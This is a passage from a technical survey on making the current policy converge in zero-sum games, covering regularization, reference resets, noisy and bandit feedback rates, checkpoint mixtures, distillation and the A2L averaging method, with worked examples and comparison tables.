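With noisy feedback, a smaller learning rate $\eta$ weakens optimism's pull toward equilibrium as much as it weakens the noise. Regularization creates a stronger pull by changing the game so that each player is penalized for straying from a reference policy. The penalty pulls the players' policies toward equilibrium at a rate proportional to $\eta$ instead of $\eta^2$. However, the policies settle at the equilibrium of the penalized game, which usually differs a little from that of the original.

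### The regularized game

Choose a reference policy for each player, a divergence $D$ and a regularization strength $\tau>0$. The regularized game replaces $L$ by

$$L_\tau(\mu,\nu)=L(\mu,\nu)+\tau D(\mu,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})-\tau D(\nu,\nu_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The minimizing player's penalty raises the loss and the maximizing player's penalty lowers it, so both prefer to stay near their references. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the references are uniform, then $D(\mu,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})=\log d-H(\mu)$, where the entropy $H$ measures how random a policy is. Penalizing the divergence then rewards randomness, and the method is called entropy regularization.

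The $xy$ example shows the effect most simply. With half the squared distance as $D$ and uniform references, the players' objective becomes $xy+\tfrac{\tau}{2}(x^2-y^2)$, and plain gradient play becomes

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta\tau)x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=(1-\eta\tau)y_t+\eta x_t.$$

Each round multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by $(1-\eta\tau)^2+\eta^2$. With $\eta=\tau=0.1$ this factor is 0.9901, so gradient play converges about as fast as the optimistic method did, without any forecast. But the learning rate can't be too large relative to $\tau$. At $\tau=0.01$ and $\eta=0.1$ the factor is 1.008, and the pair spirals outward again.

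Noise of total variance $s^2$ still adds about $\eta^2s^2$ to the mean squared distance each round, but the penalty now removes a fraction of about $2\eta\tau$ of it. The two effects balance when the mean squared distance is about $\eta s^2/(2\tau)$, which goes to zero as the learning rate falls.

The same pull exists in every matrix game. Write $z=(\mu,\nu)$ for the pair of policies and $G(z)$ for the two players' gradients side by side, with the maximizing player's sign reversed. In the original game,

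$$\langle G(z)-G(z'),\,z-z'\rangle=0$$

for any two pairs, because one player's term cancels the other's. The gradients turn the pair around the equilibrium without pulling it in. The penalties add $\tau[D(z,z')+D(z',z)]$ to the right-hand side, where $D$ between pairs is the sum over the two players. For both squared distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this is at least $\tau\|z-z'\|^2$. A game with this property is strongly monotone.

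A strongly monotone game has only one equilibrium. At an equilibrium $z^\star$ neither player gains by moving toward any other policy, so the regularized gradients satisfy $\langle G_\tau(z^\star),z-z^\star\rangle\ge0$ for every $z$. If $z'$ were a second equilibrium, the same condition would hold with $z^\star$ and $z'$ swapped, and adding the two conditions would give $\langle G_\tau(z^\star)-G_\tau(z'),z^\star-z'\rangle\le0$. Strong monotonicity makes that quantity positive unless $z^\star=z'$. The regularized game always has exactly one equilibrium, even if the original game has many.

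### Why mirror descent contracts

Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds the penalty directly to the mirror descent step. The reference policy is the "magnet":

$$\mu_{t+1}=\arg\min_\mu\big\{\eta\langle g_t,\mu\rangle+\eta\tau D(\mu,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})+D(\mu,\mu_t)\big\}.$$

With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the solution is

$$\mu_{t+1}(a)\ \propto\ \big[\mu_t(a)\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)^{\eta\tau}\,e^{-\eta g_t(a)}\big]^{1/(1+\eta\tau)}.$$

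Without the penalty ($\tau=0$), this is multiplicative weights, where the influence of a past payoff never shrinks. With the penalty, the influence of every old payoff on the exponent is multiplied by $1/(1+\eta\tau)$ each round. An action that built up a huge lead long ago therefore loses it at a steady rate. Optimistic multiplicative weights took so long because it was slow to undo such a lead.

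To see why the policies converge, compare the condition that defines $\mu_{t+1}$ with the condition that defines the regularized equilibrium $z^\star$. Subtracting one from the other and adding the two players' results gives, for the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$(1+\eta\tau)D(z^\star,z_{t+1})=D(z^\star,z_t)-D(z_{t+1},z_t)-\eta\tau D(z_{t+1},z^\star)+\eta E_t,$$

$$E_t=\langle G(z_t)-G(z_{t+1}),\,z^\star-z_{t+1}\rangle.$$

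The error $E_t$ arises because the players respond to each other's last policies and not to the next ones. It is at most the length of the step times the remaining distance, and when $\eta\le\tau$ the two negative terms are large enough to cover it. What remains is

$$D(z^\star,z_{t+1})\le\frac{D(z^\star,z_t)}{1+\eta\tau}.$$

Under the restriction $\eta\le\tau$, convergence takes on the order of $1/\tau^2$ rounds, which is slow for small $\tau$. Optimism removes the restriction by making $E_t$ smaller. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, combined optimism with regularization and proved that the divergence from the regularized equilibrium falls at least as fast as $(1-\eta\tau)^t$. For losses between 0 and 1 and $\tau\le1$, their method can use $\eta=\tfrac14$ however small $\tau$ is. At $\tau=0.01$, this reduces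 the guaranteed time to halve the divergence from about 6,900 rounds to about 280. The number of actions affects the bound only through the starting divergence, which is at most $2\log d$ when the initial policies are uniform.

### How far the equilibrium moves

Let $(\mu_\tau,\nu_\tau)$ be the regularized equilibrium with uniform references, and let $\mu'$ and $\nu'$ be best responses to it in the original game. In the regularized game neither player gains by switching to them, so

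$$L_\tau(\mu_\tau,\nu')\le L_\tau(\mu_\tau,\nu_\tau)\le L_\tau(\mu',\nu_\tau).$$

Writing out the penalties on both sides and rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{EG}(\mu_\tau,\nu_\tau)=L(\mu_\tau,\nu')-L(\mu',\nu_\tau)\le\tau\big[D(\mu',\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})+D(\nu',\nu_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

The right-hand side omits the penalties on $\mu_\tau$ and $\nu_\tau$, which would only lower it. A policy's divergence from uniform is at most $\log d$, so the gap is at most $2\tau\log d$, or $\tau(\log A+\log B)$ if the players have $A$ and $B$ actions.

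The equilibrium itself solves a pair of fixed-point equations:

$$\mu_\tau(a)\propto e^{-L(a,\nu_\tau)/\tau},\qquad \nu_\tau(b)\propto e^{L(\mu_\tau,b)/\tau}.$$

Economists call this solution a quantal response equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced it in 1995 to describe players with noisy knowledge of their payoffs, who choose better actions more often than worse ones.

Take the loss matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Let $p$ be the probability of the minimizing player's first action and $q$ that of the maximizing player's. The first row costs $q$ and the second $0.5(1-q)$, so the minimizing player is indifferent at $q=\tfrac13$. By the same calculation the maximizing player is indifferent at $p=\tfrac13$, and these are the equilibrium policies. With entropy regularization, the equations become

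$$\frac{p}{1-p}=e^{(0.5-1.5q)/\tau},\qquad\frac{q}{1-q}=e^{(1.5p-0.5)/\tau}.$$

Their solution has $p<\tfrac13<q$, and its gap in the original game is $0.5(q-p)$.

| $\tau$ | $p$ | $q$ | Gap in the original game | Bound $2\tau\log2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.303 | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.139 |
| 0.01 | 0.329 | 0.338 | 0.0046 | 0.0139 |

The gap is about a third of the bound in both rows and shrinks roughly in proportion to $\tau$. The minimizing player ends up farther from uniform than without the penalty. The penalty pulls its opponent toward uniform, so the opponent plays the first column more often, which raises the expected loss of the first row.

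### Three ways to remove the bias

A developer who knows how long training will last can choose $\tau$ small enough in advance. For a target gap $\varepsilon$, Cen and colleagues set $\tau=\varepsilon/(8\log d)$ and show that their optimistic method reaches the target in $O(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. This corresponds to a rate of $\log T/T$. With two actions per player and a target of 0.01, $\tau$ is about 0.0018, and their bound guarantees the target after about 28,000 rounds. Training longer with the same $\tau$ brings the policies closer to the regularized equilibrium, but the gap of that equilibrium does not shrink. Sokota and colleagues' guarantee has the same limit, because their method converges only to the quantal response equilibrium when the magnet is fixed.

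Another option is to decrease $\tau$ during training. *Symmetric (Optimistic) Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-agent Learning with Parameter Convergence* (Pattathil, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2022) studies entropy-regularized updates of this family. Cai, Luo and colleagues credit it with an anytime rate of $T^{-1/4}$ under exact payoff vectors, which is much slower than $\log T/T$. The schedule is also hard to tune. A smaller $\tau$ weakens the pull and, for methods without a forecast, requires a smaller learning rate. If $\tau$ falls too fast, the policies lag behind the moving equilibrium.

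A positive $\tau$ has a separate benefit, which the paper's title refers to. Programs often store a policy as logits, numbers whose exponentials are proportional to the action probabilities. When an equilibrium gives some action probability zero, differences between the logits must grow without bound as the policy approaches it. In the regularized game, each of the minimizing player's logits can settle at a finite value equal to the negative of the action's expected loss divided by $\tau$.

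The remaining option is to keep $\tau$ fixed and move the reference. The players train for a while, make their current policies the new references, and repeat. Once the reference is an equilibrium, the penalty at that equilibrium is zero, so the bias disappears. Perolat and colleagues introduced this scheme in 2021, and it was later used in DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego. They proved that the policies eventually converge, but gave no rate. Abe, Ariu and colleagues gave the first rate in *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (2023). With squared distance as the penalty, exact payoff vectors and a reset about every $\log T$ rounds, the last policy's gap is of order $\log T/\sqrt T$.

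The $xy$ example explains the square root. If the reference lies at distance $r$ from the true equilibrium, the regularized equilibrium lies at distance $r\tau/\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$. At $\tau=0.1$, each reset removes about 90% of the distance. Scaling the stakes down by a factor $c$, as in the earlier example, leaves a fraction $\tau/\sqrt{c^2+\tau^2}$ of the distance after each reset. With $c=0.01$ and the same $\tau$, halving the distance takes about 140 resets. The gap after $K$ resets is largest, of order $\tau/\sqrt K$, when $c$ is about $\tau/\sqrt K$.

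Anchoring, which solved the same problem for optimistic methods, also works here. In *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024), regularization pulls the players in stage $k$ toward a mixture that gives weight $k/(k+1)$ to the latest reference strategy and $1/(k+1)$ to the first. This small change improves the rate with exact feedback to $1/T$, up to logarithmic factors.

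These rates hold for squared distance. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual choice for neural networks, Abe and colleagues (2023) prove eventual convergence but no rate, and they assume that every stage reaches its regularized equilibrium exactly.

### What a fixed-horizon bound leaves out

A fixed-horizon bound can guarantee little before the final round. In the 28,000-round example, Cen and colleagues' bound on the regularized gap is above 1 for roughly the first 16,000 rounds, so it guarantees nothing during that time. The policies might be good much earlier, but the theorem doesn't justify stopping then. The developer also can't get a better policy by extending the run without choosing a smaller $\tau$. Cai, Luo and colleagues also point out that only an anytime bound limits each player's dynamic regret.

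The standard way to handle an unknown horizon is the doubling trick, which runs the algorithm in stages of increasing length and retunes it at the start of each. It works well for regret, but a last-iterate guarantee also has to cover the few bad rounds after each restart. Liu and colleagues claimed in 2023 that shrinking $\tau$ in this way gives a rate of about $1/T$. Cai, Luo and colleagues report a gap in the proof that leaves the rate valid for only some of the rounds. The difficulty is that when $\tau$ drops, the players start moving toward a different equilibrium, and the contraction bound on their gap jumps back up before it falls again.

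The resetting methods also require knowing the horizon $T$, though this matters less when feedback is exact. In that case, the $1/T$ bound of Abe and colleagues (2024) covers every round up to $T$, and the length of a stage depends on $T$ only through $\log T$. This is no longer true with noisy feedback.

### Rates with noisy payoff vectors

Suppose now that each player sees its whole payoff vector plus random noise with mean zero and bounded variance. Every stage of a resetting method must last long enough for the noise to average out, so there are far fewer resets. Abe and colleagues (2023) use stages of about $T^{4/5}$ rounds, which leaves $T^{1/5}$ resets. The gap is one over the square root of the number of resets, or $T^{-1/10}$. The anchored version uses longer stages, of about $T^{6/7}$ rounds, but each reset reduces the gap more, and the gap reaches $T^{-1/7}$. In a million rounds,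 these schedules reset the reference about 16 and 7 times, respectively. Both bounds apply only to the final policy.

In experiments with Gaussian noise on three-player networks of zero-sum games, the 2023 method kept converging quickly, while multiplicative weights and its optimistic version did worse. So resetting can converge much faster than its proven rate.

Three papers from 2026 improve the rates considerably without resets. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Zheng, Li and So, 2026) adds a squared-distance penalty to extragradient and to the optimistic gradient method. The resulting rates are $T^{-1/4}$ when $\tau$ is tuned to a known horizon and $t^{-1/5}$ at every round when $\tau$ decreases. Ito, Tsuchiya and colleagues obtained the same two rates in parallel work.

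A rough calculation shows where these exponents come from. Three errors contribute to the gap:

- The bias is of order $\tau$.
- The noise keeps the policies at a distance of about $\sqrt{\eta/\tau}$ from the regularized equilibrium, as in the $xy$ example.
- If $\tau$ falls like a power of $t$, the regularized equilibrium can move by about $1/t$ each round. The pull closes a fraction $\eta\tau$ of the distance per round, so the policies trail by about $1/(t\eta\tau)$.

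With a fixed $\tau$, the regularized equilibrium doesn't move, and the players only need enough rounds to get close to it, so $\eta\tau T$ should be a little above 1. Setting $\tau=T^{-1/4}$ and $\eta$ close to $T^{-3/4}$ makes the bias and the noise both about $T^{-1/4}$. When $\tau$ decreases, the equilibrium moves, which adds a third error. The best balance of the three is $\tau=t^{-1/5}$ and $\eta=t^{-3/5}$, which gives a convergence rate of $t^{-1/5}$.

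This made it look as though an anytime guarantee had to cost something. In September 2026, Kim and Alacaoglu (2026), in *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities*, proved that it does not, at least in the exponent. Their update is gradient play with a pull toward the first policy, and it uses one noisy payoff vector per round:

$$z_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big[(1-\beta_t)z_t+\beta_tz_0-\eta_t\hat G(z_t)\big],\qquad \beta_t\sim\frac1t,\quad\eta_t\sim t^{-3/4}.$$

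Here $\hat G$ is the noisy version of $G$, and Proj returns the nearest valid pair of policies. The pull is equivalent to a squared-distance penalty of strength $\tau_t=\beta_t/\eta_t$, which falls like $t^{-1/4}$. By the rough calculation above, these policies could trail the regularized equilibrium by a constant distance. Kim and Alacaoglu avoid comparing the two by following the path the algorithm would take without noise, which they show moves by at most order $1/t$ each round. When a learner's policy moves little relative to its learning rate, the learner has little left to gain by changing it. Dividing $1/t$ by the learning rate, which is of order $t^{-3/4}$, therefore bounds the gap on that path by order $t^{-1/4}$. The noisy policies stay within about $t^{-1/4}$ of the path on average.

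| Method | Rate for the current policy | Holds at every round | Rate after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets (Abe and colleagues, 2023) | $T^{-1/10}$ | No | 0.25 |
| Resets with anchoring (Abe and colleagues, 2024) | $T^{-1/7}$ | No | 0.14 |
| Fixed $\tau$ (Zheng and colleagues) | $T^{-1/4}$ | No | 0.03 |
| Decreasing $\tau$ (Zheng and colleagues) | $t^{-1/5}$ | Yes | 0.06 |
| Decreasing pull to the first policy (Kim and Alacaoglu) | $t^{-1/4}$ | Yes | 0.03 |

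The last column omits constants and logarithms, so it is useful for comparing exponents but not for predicting gaps. All the bounds are on the expected gap. The table leaves out a 2024 method by Chen and Mazumdar, which Zheng and colleagues list at $T^{-1/6}$ under extra smoothness assumptions. A matrix game appears to meet these assumptions because its second derivatives are constant.

The newest exponent has made only a small difference in practice so far. On random games with 50 actions per player, Kim and Alacaoglu's method performed about as well as the earlier 2026 methods or slightly better. Its regret bound is of order $T^{3/4}$, well above the $\sqrt T$ that standard algorithms achieve. The average policy also still has a better rate, $T^{-1/2}$. Kim and Alacaoglu's second algorithm matches that rate for the current policy, but it has to evaluate the same random sample at two different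 policies. This is possible when sampling rows from a stored matrix, but not when two players can play each round only once.

All of these results assume that the noise has bounded variance, or variance that grows only with the distance from the starting policy. Importance-weighted estimates violate this assumption when an action becomes rare, so regularized methods for bandit feedback, such as the one by Fiegel and colleagues (2025), need a separate analysis.

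## Deploying an average of past policies instead

The average policy still converges faster than the current one when players see only their own payoffs. Fiegel and colleagues (2025) note that with EXP3-IX, a form of multiplicative weights that caps its importance-weighted estimates, the average policy is within order $t^{-1/2}$ of equilibrium at every round $t$, with high probability and ignoring logarithms. They also prove that no uncoupled method can guarantee that the current policy's root-mean-square gap shrinks faster than order $t^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants too, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about 10,000 rounds for the average policy and 100 million for the current one. A developer who freezes the policy before deployment can use the average and get the faster rate.

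Playing the average in the final round, as described earlier, turns this into a fixed-horizon guarantee of order $T^{-1/2}$ for the last policy. The regularized method that Fiegel and colleagues (2025) designed for a known horizon has a weaker bound, of order $T^{-1/4}$. A fixed-horizon guarantee alone is therefore no reason to prefer an algorithm to averaging. Neural networks are hard to average, which is a better reason, but a program can play the average of neural policies exactly without computing it.

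### Drawing one checkpoint per game

Suppose the developer has saved the minimizing player's policies $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_T$. Before each game, the program privately draws one of them, choosing $\mu_t$ with probability $w_t$ (which is $1/T$ for the plain average), and plays it. In a matrix game, the program then plays action $a$ with probability $\sum_t w_t\mu_t(a)=\bar\mu(a)$. By linearity, its expected loss against any opposing policy $\nu$ is

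$$\sum_t w_t\,L(\mu_t,\nu)=L(\bar\mu,\nu).$$

An opponent who doesn't know which checkpoint was drawn can do no better against this mixture than against $\bar\mu$. In the four-round cycle described at the beginning, the minimizing player's checkpoints play actions 1, 2, 2 and 1 with certainty. An opponent who knows which checkpoint was drawn wins every game, but a uniform draw among the four plays each action with probability 1/2, which is the equilibrium policy.

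Steinberger (2019) applied this idea to poker in *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) is a standard family of algorithms for such games, and in most versions only the average policy converges. Steinberger's program stores the network from every iteration, draws one at the start of a game and uses it for the whole game, so playing takes no more computation than it would with a single policy.

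### Why the draw must last the whole game

In a game with several moves, a policy has a distribution over actions for each decision point, and policies are easy to average incorrectly. For example, an average might give equal weight to two checkpoints. Checkpoint A always continues and then plays Left, while checkpoint B continues with probability 0.1 and then plays Right.

| Policy | Stops | Continues, then Left | Continues, then Right |
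|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Checkpoint B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| One draw per game | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Average at each move separately | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.275 |

With one checkpoint drawn per game, the player continues with probability 0.55 and, after continuing, plays Left with probability $0.5/0.55$, or about 0.91. Averaging move by move wrongly gives 0.5 for Left because it doesn't account for how rarely B continues. Drawing a new checkpoint at every move produces the same error.

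This mistake can produce a policy that is worse than either checkpoint. Suppose that continuing and then playing Right loses 1, and everything else loses nothing. A's expected loss is 0, B's is 0.1 and the mixture's is 0.05, but the move-by-move average's is 0.275.

The correct average weights each checkpoint by how likely it is to reach the decision point $s$:

$$\bar\mu(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,\rho_t(s)\,\mu_t(a\mid s)}{\sum_t w_t\,\rho_t(s)}.$$

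Here $\rho_t(s)$ is the product of the probabilities that $\mu_t$ gives to the player's own earlier actions on the way to $s$. It omits the probabilities of the opponent's moves and of chance events because these are the same for every checkpoint. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) uses this kind of average to extend fictitious play, a classical learning method, to games with several moves.

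The formula matches the mixture because its terms cancel over a complete game. If the player takes action $a$ at $s$ and next has to move at $s'$, then $\rho_t(s)\mu_t(a\mid s)=\rho_t(s')$, so the numerator at one decision point is the denominator at the next. Multiplying the player's action probabilities over the whole game leaves only the last numerator, which is the probability that the mixture makes all those moves. So every possible course of the game has the same probability under $\bar\mu$ as under the mixture, whatever the opponent does.

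By Kuhn's theorem (1953), a player with perfect recall, meaning one that remembers its own earlier moves and observations, can replace any random choice among complete plans with separate random choices at each decision point. Expected loss is linear in the probabilities of complete plans, so the regret identity for matrix games still applies, and the mixture's gap equals the players' combined regret divided by $T$. The guarantee holds even against an opponent who guesses the checkpoint from its moves during the game, because choosing a checkpoint at the start and randomizing at each decision point produce the same moves with the same probabilities.

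For a language model, each token (a word or part of a word) is a move, so averaging several checkpoints' next-token probabilities would repeat the error in the table. To avoid this, a single checkpoint has to write everything the model contributes to a debate.

### Compressing the mixture into one network

A developer who wants a single network can use distillation, which trains a new network, the student, to imitate the mixture. If one checkpoint plays the whole of each game, the training data has the right weights automatically. In the example, 1,000 games by each checkpoint produce 1,000 records of Left and about 100 of Right, and a student that fits those frequencies plays Left with probability 0.91.

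Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, trained poker agents this way. One network in each agent learned to beat the opponent's past play, and another learned to imitate the agent's own past best responses. The second network's memory held a uniform random sample of all the best-response behaviour so far. When they kept only the most recent behaviour in it, learning diverged.

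The method remains in use. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) introduced Deep CFR, which trains a separate network to approximate the average of past policies. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) also trains such a network, minimizing the squared difference between the network's probabilities and stored ones.

Distillation adds two kinds of error. The memory holds a finite sample, so it may misrepresent rarely visited decision points, and the student may fit the sample imperfectly. Steinberger measured the combined effect in a large poker game by comparing Deep CFR's student with the exact mixture of the same stored networks. Their action probabilities differed by a total of 0.012 on average at the first decision and 0.175 after five player actions. The exact mixture also beat the student in direct play, and it was less exploitable in Leduc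 poker, a small test game, even though Steinberger chose settings that favoured the student. The two were closer in a larger variant of Leduc.

Bounding these errors also bounds exploitability, but only if the error bound holds at every decision point. Suppose that at each one, the student and the mixture would choose different actions at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time if their random choices were matched as closely as possible. If a player moves at most $H$ times per game, the two play differently in at most a fraction $H\varepsilon$ of games, and the student's worst-case loss is at most $H\varepsilon$ higher. This condition is hard to meet because the training data covers only situations that arose in training, and an opponent who wants to exploit the student can steer toward others.

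*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) gives a simple example. The opponent chooses which of two states comes next, and at equilibrium it almost never chooses one of them, because that would be a mistake against the true equilibrium policy. The student therefore has little or no data on how to play in that state, so the opponent goes there and exploits the student.

*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) adapts an earlier result to show that a student can be about as exploitable as the game allows even if it matches an equilibrium exactly in every state the equilibrium visits. If the equilibrium visits every state, exact imitation recovers it. For imperfect imitation, *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) proves a bound that depends on how much more often a deviating opponent reaches a state than that state appears in the data. Bergerault and colleagues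 avoid this dependence by assuming that each player's equilibrium policy is the best choice against every opponent. This assumption excludes games like the two-action example, where the best action depends on what the opponent does.

All of these results concern students that learn from a fixed dataset. A developer who still has the checkpoints can also run them against any opponent, including one trained to exploit the student, and add those games to the data. This should make the student harder to exploit, but the bound still requires the student to be accurate at decision points that no training opponent has reached.

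Averaging the networks' weights is simpler still, but it has no comparable guarantee. A network's output is not linear in its weights, so averaging the weights can produce a policy very different from the average of the policies. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute $\max(x,0)-\max(-x,0)$, which equals $x$. Swapping the hidden units changes the order of the weights but not the output. Averaging the two sets of weights gives zero for every weight, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

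Checkpoints from one training run are usually more alike than that, and averaging their weights may work well in practice. But even if the output were linear in the weights across the checkpoints, averaging the weights would average the policies at each decision point separately. In the example with A and B, that gives Left a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.91.

### Storage, leaked draws and weak checkpoints

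Storing every checkpoint takes little space in poker. Steinberger calculates that a Deep CFR network takes less than 400 kilobytes, so 25,000 of them fit in 10 gigabytes. In the large poker game, the stored networks took 120 megabytes, while the memory for training each student took about 25 gigabytes. Checkpoints of large language models take much more space. A model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 200 gigabytes, so a thousand checkpoints would take 200 terabytes.

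One reply is to keep a random subset, an option that *DREAM* (2020) mentions for the poker method. For a matrix game, a standard bound on random averages (Hoeffding's inequality) limits the damage. If the developer keeps $K$ checkpoints drawn independently at random, then with probability 95% the player's worst-case loss rises by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(20d)}{2K}}.$$

With 100 actions, the bound is about 0.06 for 1,000 checkpoints and 0.19 for 100. It doesn't depend on the length of training, but in a game with several moves, $d$ becomes the number of complete plans available to the opponent, which can be enormous. Steinberger found that keeping a random subset of up to 1,000 networks made exploitability in Leduc level off and oscillate. Keeping checkpoints at regular intervals can be worse, because a developer who saved every fourth policy of the four-round cycle would have many copies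 of the same fully exploitable policy.

The draw also has to stay secret. An opponent who learns it can respond to the particular checkpoint, which raises the player's worst-case loss from $\max_\nu\sum_t w_tL(\mu_t,\nu)$ to $\sum_t w_t\max_\nu L(\mu_t,\nu)$. In the four-round cycle, it rises from 0.5 to 1. The program should make a new draw for every game, because an opponent who met the same checkpoint repeatedly could work out which one it was. Ordinary mixed policies also rely on a secret draw, but that draw selects one action rather than a policy for the entire game.

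A more serious objection is that some checkpoints, especially early ones, may be very poor. Giving later checkpoints more weight helps, unless they are still cycling. Steinberger draws the network from iteration $t$ with probability proportional to $t$, so the first tenth of the checkpoints play only about 1% of games. The regret bound must then use the same weights, as it does for the CFR variant behind Steinberger's program. The guarantee is about the expected loss over the draw, so a developer who can't accept a very bad policy in even a small share of games needs a bound on each checkpoint, which averaging doesn't provide.

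### Playing the running average during training

Storing a mixture of past policies also doesn't help during learning, because the policies being played may still be far from equilibrium. Cai, Luo and colleagues have the players use the running average instead. Their method, A2L (average to last), turns any learning algorithm whose average policy converges into one whose current policy converges.

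Each player runs an inner learner, which produces policies $\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots$ that the player never uses directly. In round $t$, the minimizing player uses $\bar\mu_t$, the average of the first $t$ of them, and its opponent uses $\bar\nu_t$. With payoff-vector feedback, the minimizing player sees

$$\bar g_t(a)=L(a,\bar\nu_t)=\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t}L(a,\nu_s).$$

The inner learner needs $g_t(a)=L(a,\nu_t)$, the feedback it would have received if both inner learners had played directly. The player recovers it by subtraction:

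$$g_t=t\,\bar g_t-(t-1)\,\bar g_{t-1}.$$

For example, if an action's loss is 0.5 in round 99 and 0.505 in round 100, its recovered loss is $50.5-49.5=1$. The inner learners therefore receive the same losses and produce the same policies as they would if they played each other directly. Each player's current policy is the average of its inner learner's policies so far. Neither player needs to see the other's policy or share any randomness.

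With optimistic multiplicative weights as the inner learner, Cai, Luo and colleagues prove that the gap at every round $T$ is at most

$$\frac{4\log d}{T}$$

when $\eta=\tfrac12$. That inner learner's own last policy can be arbitrarily slow to converge, but its average is not. With two actions per player, the bound reaches 0.01 after about 280 rounds, compared with about 28,000 for the regularized method of Cen and colleagues. The anchored methods also have a $1/T$ rate, but their bounds grow polynomially with the number of actions instead of logarithmically.

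The method depends on both players using it. If the opponent's policy isn't a running average, the recovered losses can be as large as $t$. Cai, Luo and colleagues suggest that each player track its own regret and switch to a standard algorithm if that regret grows faster than $\log T$, which can't happen when both players follow the method. This keeps regret to order $\sqrt T$ against any opponent. A2L also requires losses that are linear in each player's policy. It still requires averaging, so with neural networks the players would again have to store checkpoints or distil them.

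### What the subtraction does to sampled payoffs

The recovery step magnifies errors. If the player's estimate of $\bar g_t$ is off by $\Delta_t$, the recovered vector is off by

$$t\Delta_t-(t-1)\Delta_{t-1}.$$

At round 100, an error of 0.01 in one estimate becomes an error of about 1, as large as the whole range of losses. With bandit feedback, the players therefore have to measure each average policy's payoffs very accurately before they update. Cai, Luo and colleagues divide play into phases. In phase $t$, each player does the following:

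1. It mixes its running average with a little exploration, playing $\bar\mu_t$ with probability $1-1/t$ and a uniformly random action with probability $1/t$.
2. It keeps this policy fixed for about $d\log(1/\delta)\,t^4$ rounds, where $\delta$ controls the probability that the guarantee fails.
3. For each action, it averages the losses that it saw when it played that action.
4. It recovers the inner learner's feedback by subtraction and updates the inner learner once.

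Exploration alone gives each action about a fraction $1/(td)$ of the rounds, or $t^3\log(1/\delta)$ samples. The error of an average falls like one over the square root of the number of samples, so $\Delta_t$ is of order $t^{-3/2}$. Multiplying by $t$ leaves an error of order $t^{-1/2}$ in the recovered vector. (The opponent's exploration also shifts the measured losses, but the shifts in consecutive phases nearly cancel in the subtraction and leave an error of order $1/t$.)

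Adding up errors of size $t^{-1/2}$ over $t$ phases would give the inner learner a regret of order $\sqrt t$ and the average policy a gap of order $t^{-1/2}$. Cai, Luo and colleagues get a better bound because the errors also largely cancel. Each error $t\Delta_t$ enters the feedback once with a plus sign and once, a phase later, with a minus sign, so it harms the learner only to the extent that the learner's policy changes between those phases. The regret bound for optimistic multiplicative weights contains a negative term that grows with the square of such changes, which offsets most of this harm. The remainder is the sum of the squared errors, $\sum_s s^2\Delta_s^2$, which is of order $\sum_s 1/s$, or $\log t$.

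Up to logarithms, the average policy in phase $t$ is therefore within order $1/t$ of equilibrium, and exploration adds another $1/t$. The first $t$ phases take on the order of $d\,t^5$ rounds. After $k$ rounds, the players have reached a phase of order $(k/d)^{1/5}$, so the gap of the current policy is of order

$$d^{1/5}\,k^{-1/5}.$$

This holds with high probability at every round, but the phases quickly become very long. With two actions per player and $\delta=0.01$, the players are in phase 14 after a million rounds. They have updated their inner learners 13 times and still choose a uniformly random action in one round out of 14. The average policy of EXP3-IX, which the players don't have to play, improves like $k^{-1/2}$ over the same million rounds.

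The required phase length depends on what the players observe. Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics*, use A2L with phases of about $t^3$ rounds and reach a rate of $k^{-1/4}$. Each player observes the exact expected loss $L(\mu_t,\nu_t)$ of the policies in use, not the loss of one sampled pair of actions. A player can then compare its average policy with one that differs from it by only $1/t^2$, and divide the difference in losses by $1/t^2$ to estimate how the alternative would have done. The opponent's policy varies by the same small amount, so the noise this adds stays bounded after the division. With sampled actions, the division would multiply the sampling noise by $t^2$, so this rate is not comparable to the rate for sampled actions.

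## How fast the current policy can converge when each player sees only its own payoff

Under bandit feedback, the average policy comes within order $t^{-1/2}$ of equilibrium, but A2L brings the current policy only within order $t^{-1/5}$. In 2023, the best method for the current policy had a rate of $T^{-1/8}$, and the only known limit was that no method could converge faster than $T^{-1/2}$. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023) called the optimal rate an important open question. It also suggested that the best possible rate might be slower than $T^{-1/2}$, since Muthukumar and colleagues had shown that the current policies of some low-regret algorithms never converge. Fiegel and colleagues (2025) confirmed that the best possible rate is slower, using a family of two-action games in which a player learns more slowly the closer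 its opponent gets to equilibrium.

### Two games that look the same at equilibrium

The games have the loss matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac23-\varepsilon & \tfrac13+\varepsilon\\[2pt] \tfrac13 & \tfrac23\end{pmatrix},$$

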